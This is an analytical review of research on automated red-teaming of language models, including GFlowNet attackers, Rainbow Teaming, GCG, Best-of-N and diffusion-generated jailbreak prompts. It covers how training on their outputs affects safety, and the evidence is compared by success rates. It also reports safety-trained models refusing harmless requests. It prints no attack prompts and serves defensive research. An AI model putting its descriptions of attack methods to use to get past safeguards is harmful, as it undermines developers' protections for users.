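In a cross-attack test, researchers train one copy of the target model on each method's test cases, then attack every copy with every method. Lee and colleagues did this with Gemma-2b-it and six methods, including few-shot prompting, plain reinforcement learning, curiosity-driven red teaming, and their GFlowNet with and without its second stage. Each method supplied 1,024 test cases for training. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's test cases best resisted attacks from the other reinforcement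 learning methods, and none of the other copies withstood attacks from the two-stage GFlowNet.

Lee and colleagues credit the diversity of their test cases, but the training sets also differed in attack success. At the success rates measured against Gemma-2b-it, 1,024 attempts would yield about 870 successes from the two-stage GFlowNet, about 190 from few-shot prompting, about 120 from the GFlowNet's first stage alone, and none from curiosity-driven red teaming. Plain reinforcement learning would yield about 1,000, nearly all of them copies of one prompt. The best training set therefore had by far the most distinct successes, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of attack success.

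Two of the attacks were also too weak to test a defence. The curiosity-driven attacker had never succeeded against the original model, so any copy of that model would seem to resist it. Plain reinforcement learning gave the copies only one prompt to resist.

Kwon and colleagues ran a cross-attack test on a small Qwen model. The table gives each attack's success rate over 1,024 test cases, averaged over three runs.

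| Attack | Original target | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

The copy trained on the older GFlowNet's test cases still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's. The copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's test cases failed on only 0.03% of the older GFlowNet's, which is one failure across three runs. This comparison is the most informative in the table because the two attackers had nearly the same success rate against the original target. Their successful test cases differed much more in diversity, with Stable-GFlowNet's forming 134 clusters and the older GFlowNet's forming 18. The two methods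 also used different fluency rules, which may have contributed to the result.

The other two training sets are harder to compare, since Rainbow Teaming succeeded 66% of the time and Jailbreak-R1 only 7%. The weak protection from Jailbreak-R1's test cases may reflect how few of them worked on this target.

Jailbreak-R1 is a more useful attacker here because its developers trained it against other models. It succeeded 7.4% of the time against the original target, 3.0% against the copy trained on the older GFlowNet's test cases, and 0.6% against the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's, or about 75, 30 and 6 successes per 1,024 attempts. The numbers are small, but Stable-GFlowNet's more varied test cases seem to also protect against an attacker that was trained differently.

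### What attacks from the compared methods leave out

Suppose method A generates requests about fraud and weapons, while method B generates only requests about fraud. A model trained on A's test cases will probably resist B's, but a model trained on B's will probably fail on A's weapons requests. That would show that A covers more than B. But if neither method generates requests in Swahili, both models could fail on every harmful request in Swahili, and the cross-attack test would not detect it.

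The methods may also miss the same kinds of harm. Kwon and colleagues' two GFlowNet attackers started from the same Qwen model, trained on the same example prompts, and learned from the same judge, Llama Guard 3. If that judge fails to detect a kind of harm, training would not reward either attacker for producing it, and the final test, which uses the same judge, would not count it either.

A low attack success rate can also come from a model refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. The copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's test cases failed on less than 1% of every method's attacks, but Kwon and colleagues' main results don't include an over-refusal check that could rule this out.

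Finally, the attackers had trained against the original target. A real adversary can study the new model and look for what still works.

### Tests on outside benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing their models on prompts from other researchers. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 chatbot on successful test cases from plain reinforcement learning, curiosity-driven red teaming or DiveR-CT, making three models for each method. They then tested the models on three public collections of harmful prompts. The models trained on test cases from DiveR-CT were the safest, followed by those from curiosity-driven red teaming and then plain reinforcement learning.

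The comparison between DiveR-CT and the curiosity method is fairly well controlled. Both attackers succeeded about 69% of the time, and the researchers kept only test cases that passed the same judge. They drew refusals from the same list and mixed in the same ordinary instructions at the same ratio, so the sets should have been equal in size. DiveR-CT's test cases were more diverse by most measures.

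The main weakness of this evidence is that it doesn't rule out over-refusal. DiveR-CT's successes included harmless requests that the judge had scored wrongly, and a model trained to refuse a wide range of odd requests could do well on harmful prompts by refusing more of everything. Zhao and colleagues checked general ability with multiple-choice tests, which don't detect over-refusal. GPT-2 also had little safety training, so the result may not carry over to a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

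Samvelyan and colleagues tested a stronger model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times to produce 1,500 prompts, fine-tuned the model on 1,200 of them paired with refusals, and kept the prompts from three runs for testing.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out Rainbow Teaming prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
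| PAIR, a different attack method | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |

The held-out prompts came from the same grid of risk categories and tactics as the training prompts, so the fall to 0.3% shows only that the model had learned to resist familiar combinations. PAIR is a better test of unfamiliar attacks, but it rarely succeeded even before training.

The new search is the hardest test because it looked for prompts that worked on the fine-tuned model. Its 39% success rate shows how much a fixed set of attacks can overstate safety. Once the search could adapt, it still found many successful prompts within the same categories and tactics.

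Samvelyan and colleagues didn't test a less diverse training set for comparison, so their experiment shows that training on Rainbow Teaming prompts helps, but not that the prompts' variety is the reason. A reward model, which scores responses as people might, rated the fine-tuned model slightly less helpful than the original (0.513 against 0.518). The researchers didn't report how often the fine-tuned model refused harmless requests that look like attacks.

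### Varying wording, intent and tactic one at a time

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on TRIDENT and six older datasets, then tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the response the highest of five harm scores. The average attack success rate was 38% without safety training, 10.4% after training on WildBreak (the best of the older datasets), and 7.3% after training on TRIDENT's disguised requests.

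The paper's abstract and introduction give slightly different figures for the reduction in harm. In the results table, TRIDENT's average harm score was 1.89, about 13% lower than WildBreak's 2.17. One of the seven benchmarks came from TRIDENT's own data, which gave it an advantage there, and WildBreak had the lower attack success rate on two of the other six. The result is also weak evidence that varied tactics in particular make models safer, since WildBreak covers its tactics more evenly than TRIDENT does.

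Wu and colleagues then tried to vary wording, intent and tactic separately. They reduced variety in wording by selecting requests that shared many word sequences, or by having a model rewrite requests in simpler words. They reduced variety in tactics by disguising every request with the same rewriting method. The table shows each model's ASR averaged over seven benchmarks. The two comparisons used somewhat different benchmarks, so their starting points differ.

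| What varied | Training data | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | No safety training | 27% |
| Wording | Requests with similar wording | 19% |
| Wording | Requests rewritten in simpler words | 19% |
| Wording | Original requests, with varied wording | 12% |
| Tactic | No safety training | 37% |
| Tactic | One rewriting method | 24% |
| Tactic | A different rewriting method | 20% |
| Tactic | Six rewriting methods mixed | 10% |

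The more varied set did better in both comparisons of wording. But selecting similar requests probably reduced the variety of intents too, because requests that share many word sequences often ask for similar things. Rewriting requests preserves their intents better, so that comparison is stronger evidence that wording matters, even though rewriting could have made the requests less natural or less specific.

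The comparison of tactics controlled well for intent by keeping the underlying requests the same, but it did not control for attack success. For the mixed set, Wu and colleagues kept a disguised request only if it got past Llama 3.1 8B, and they describe no such filter for the single-method sets. In a separate test on the chat version of that model, the mixed set succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 8% or 9% for requests disguised with either single method. Some of the mixed set's advantage could therefore come from containing more successful attacks.

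The benchmarks also favoured the mixed set. Wu and colleagues had rewritten two of the seven with methods from the mix, so the mixed set already contained those tactics. Without these two benchmarks, the average ASR is 12% for the mixed set and 21% and 17% for the single-method sets. The mixed set still does best, but its lead over the better single method falls from 10 percentage points to 5.

To test the effect of varied intent, the researchers trained one model on requests from two risk domains, violent and non-violent crimes, and another on requests from all 14. The first was somewhat safer in its two domains and less safe in the others. If two training sets are the same size, one spread evenly over 14 domains has a seventh as many examples per domain as one spread evenly over two. Varied intent therefore protects a model in more domains, but somewhat less well in those a narrower set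 would have focused on.

Wu and colleagues used only requests of 20 to 50 tokens to control for wording in that comparison. This controls length, but requests about two kinds of crime will still share more vocabulary than requests about 14 kinds of harm. The test requests also came from TRIDENT, so the result does not show how either model handles intents that TRIDENT missed.

### Natural prompts and optimized strings

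Evidence on fluency is harder to interpret, because researchers have compared natural prompts with gibberish only as parts of larger training methods. In 2024, HarmBench's developers trained a model to resist GCG, an attack that searches for token strings, usually unreadable, that make a model comply. Hu and colleagues tested MixAT, a newer method that also trains on GCG's strings, but not the HarmBench model.

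Distributional Adversarial Training, the researchers' own method, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in text before a passage as well as after it. The researchers gave the model a harmful response and had it write prompts that might have come before it. For each harmful request in HarmBench's training set, they generated 1,000 candidates and kept the 16 that worked best, 1,600 in total.

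During training, a program also slightly changes the numbers that represent each prompt's tokens inside the target model to make the harmful response more likely. The model then learns to refuse despite those changes. MixAT combines such changes with optimized strings. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark. Under "Any attack", a request counts as a success if it was broken by at least one of the attacks in the table or by either of two others not shown.

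| Further training | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion model's prompts | Any attack | Safe XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Internal changes only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Optimized strings and internal changes (MixAT) | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion model's prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Diffusion model's prompts and internal changes | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

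At least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests with Hu and colleagues' method, compared with 77% with MixAT. Over-refusal does not explain the gap, since both models answered about 46% of XSTest's safe questions. But nearly all of the gap comes from the diffusion model's prompts, the same kind of prompt that Hu and colleagues trained on, and MixAT did slightly better against GCG. A cross-attack test has the same limitation.

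Training on one kind of text gave limited protection against another. MixAT resisted optimized strings but failed on 77% of the diffusion model's natural prompts. Training on those prompts alone left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N, which repeatedly alters a request at random. A developer who expects deliberate attackers therefore shouldn't train on natural prompts alone.

All the training methods in the table also made the model less likely to answer safe questions. The original model answered 66% of them, so the fall to 46% means the refusal rate rose from 34% to 54%. A developer would have to weigh these extra refusals against the improvement in safety.

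### More prompts or better prompts

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of prompts they kept for each harmful request. Training on 16 prompts per request instead of one reduced the success rate of the diffusion model's attacks from 54% to 22%, while the share of safe questions answered stayed at about 40%. They used the same harmful requests and the same number of training updates, so training with one prompt per request repeated each prompt more often.

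This is fairly good evidence that different ways of making the same request are more useful than repetition. The additional prompts ranked below the first one for attack success, so higher success does not explain the improvement. But the attack again came from the method that generated the training prompts, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar tactics.

In another experiment, they compared the 16 best prompts per request with the 16 worst, at equal willingness to answer safe questions.

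| Prompts kept per harmful request | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| 16 worst | 39% |
| 1 best | 46% |
| 16 best | 78% |

One successful prompt per request was more useful than 16 that rarely worked, and 16 successful ones were better still. A developer should therefore check that test cases succeed before adding more for variety.

The worst prompts may also have been less fluent, because the diffusion model's output varied in linguistic quality, but the prompts were ranked by attack success. None of the safety-training experiments described here varies fluency alone, so they don't establish that natural test cases protect ordinary users better, though this is plausible.

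### Varying the harmful responses instead

A varied training set can also come from varied responses to the same prompts. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the harmful requests fixed and searches for many different unsafe replies. The program generates many short beginnings of replies, keeps a selection that is varied and probable under the target model, and extends only those.

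The researchers used the unsafe replies to train the target on what not to say. After this training, attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% when the unsafe replies came from ordinary random sampling and 41% when they came from diverse beam search, an older method for generating varied text. The abstract describes the reductions as 33% and 41% greater, but those percentages match how much lower the final attack success rate was, in relative terms, than the other two rates.

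The new method also found more failures, which could explain part of its advantage. With 16 replies per request, it found at least one unsafe reply for 83% of requests on average, compared with 45% for ordinary sampling and 43% for diverse beam search. It could therefore have supplied examples for many requests where the other methods found no unsafe replies.

The finding makes it harder to compare sets of prompts. If a training method uses the harmful replies, as direct preference optimization does, one set may work better because the replies it elicits are more varied. This problem does not arise when developers fine-tune only on refusals, because they discard the harmful replies.

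Variety may also help the classifiers that detect failures. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) generated harmful or unreliable responses by altering a model's internal state, then trained classifiers on them. Data from this method beat data from prompting on three of four kinds of failure, but only in 41 of the 136 configurations tested.

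Deshpande and colleagues found that a combined score for success, coherence and diversity tracked the classifiers' quality more consistently than success and coherence alone. The combined score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. Because the result concerns detection rather than a target model's own behaviour, it supports the value of diverse data for safety training only indirectly.

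### How to run a fair test

A fair test would change one property of the training set at a time. A developer who has reserved two of ten tactics for testing could build four training sets of 1,600 test cases each.

| Training set | Intents | Tactics | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 100 | 8 | Ordinary |
| Few intents | 10 | 8 | Ordinary |
| Few tactics | 100 | 2 | Ordinary |
| Low fluency | 100 | 8 | Low |

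The developer should remove near-duplicates from all four sets. Otherwise, the narrower sets might do worse because they contain copies, and the developer would learn little about intents or tactics. The low-fluency set should contain the same requests and tactics as the varied set, but in wording to which a reference model assigns lower probability.

The four sets of test cases need similar success rates against the original target. The developer can sample 20 responses to each candidate test case, score them with a judge that played no part in generating the test cases, and group the candidates by success rate. Each set should then take the same number of test cases from each group. Matching only the average would treat a set where every test case works half the time as equivalent to one where half always work and the rest never do.

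The safe responses should be equally good in every training set, so one model should write them all under the same instructions. If the developer reused one response for every test case with the same intent, the set with few intents would have only 10 different responses, while the others would have 100. To avoid this, the developer should write a separate response for each test case or draw from the same list of refusals for every set. If training also uses harmful responses, their number and variety should match across sets.

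Each set of test cases needs the same number of harmless prompts, made by the same method from that set's own requests. The general instructions can be identical across sets. All the models should train for the same number of updates.

**Unseen tactics.** The main test should use new requests that rely on the two reserved tactics. A second test can use requests with tactics from training, to show whether any improvement is limited to those tactics. People should check a sample of the responses in both tests, in case the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

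The models should also answer harmless prompts, including some that use the reserved tactics, to measure over-refusal. A model that fails on 5% of attacks but refuses 50% of harmless prompts is not clearly better than one that fails on 8% and refuses 10%. The developer can adjust the weight of the harmless data and compare the models at equal over-refusal, much as Hu and colleagues did when comparing the best and worst prompts.

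The test also has to be large enough. With 500 attacks and an ASR near 10%, chance can produce a gap of almost 4 percentage points between two equally safe models. The uncertainty is larger if attacks with the same tactic tend to succeed or fail together, because 500 attacks that use two tactics then provide much less information than 500 unrelated ones. The developer can reduce this problem by repeating the experiment five times and reserving a different pair of tactics each time. The two tactics in the "few tactics" set should change too, in case one pair resembles the reserved ones.

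Each finished model should then be tested against a new attacker that trains against it. The attacker should come from a method that supplied none of the training data and use the same amount of compute against every model. Fixed attacks are not enough, since Rainbow Teaming had a 39% success rate against a model that had resisted nearly all its held-out prompts.
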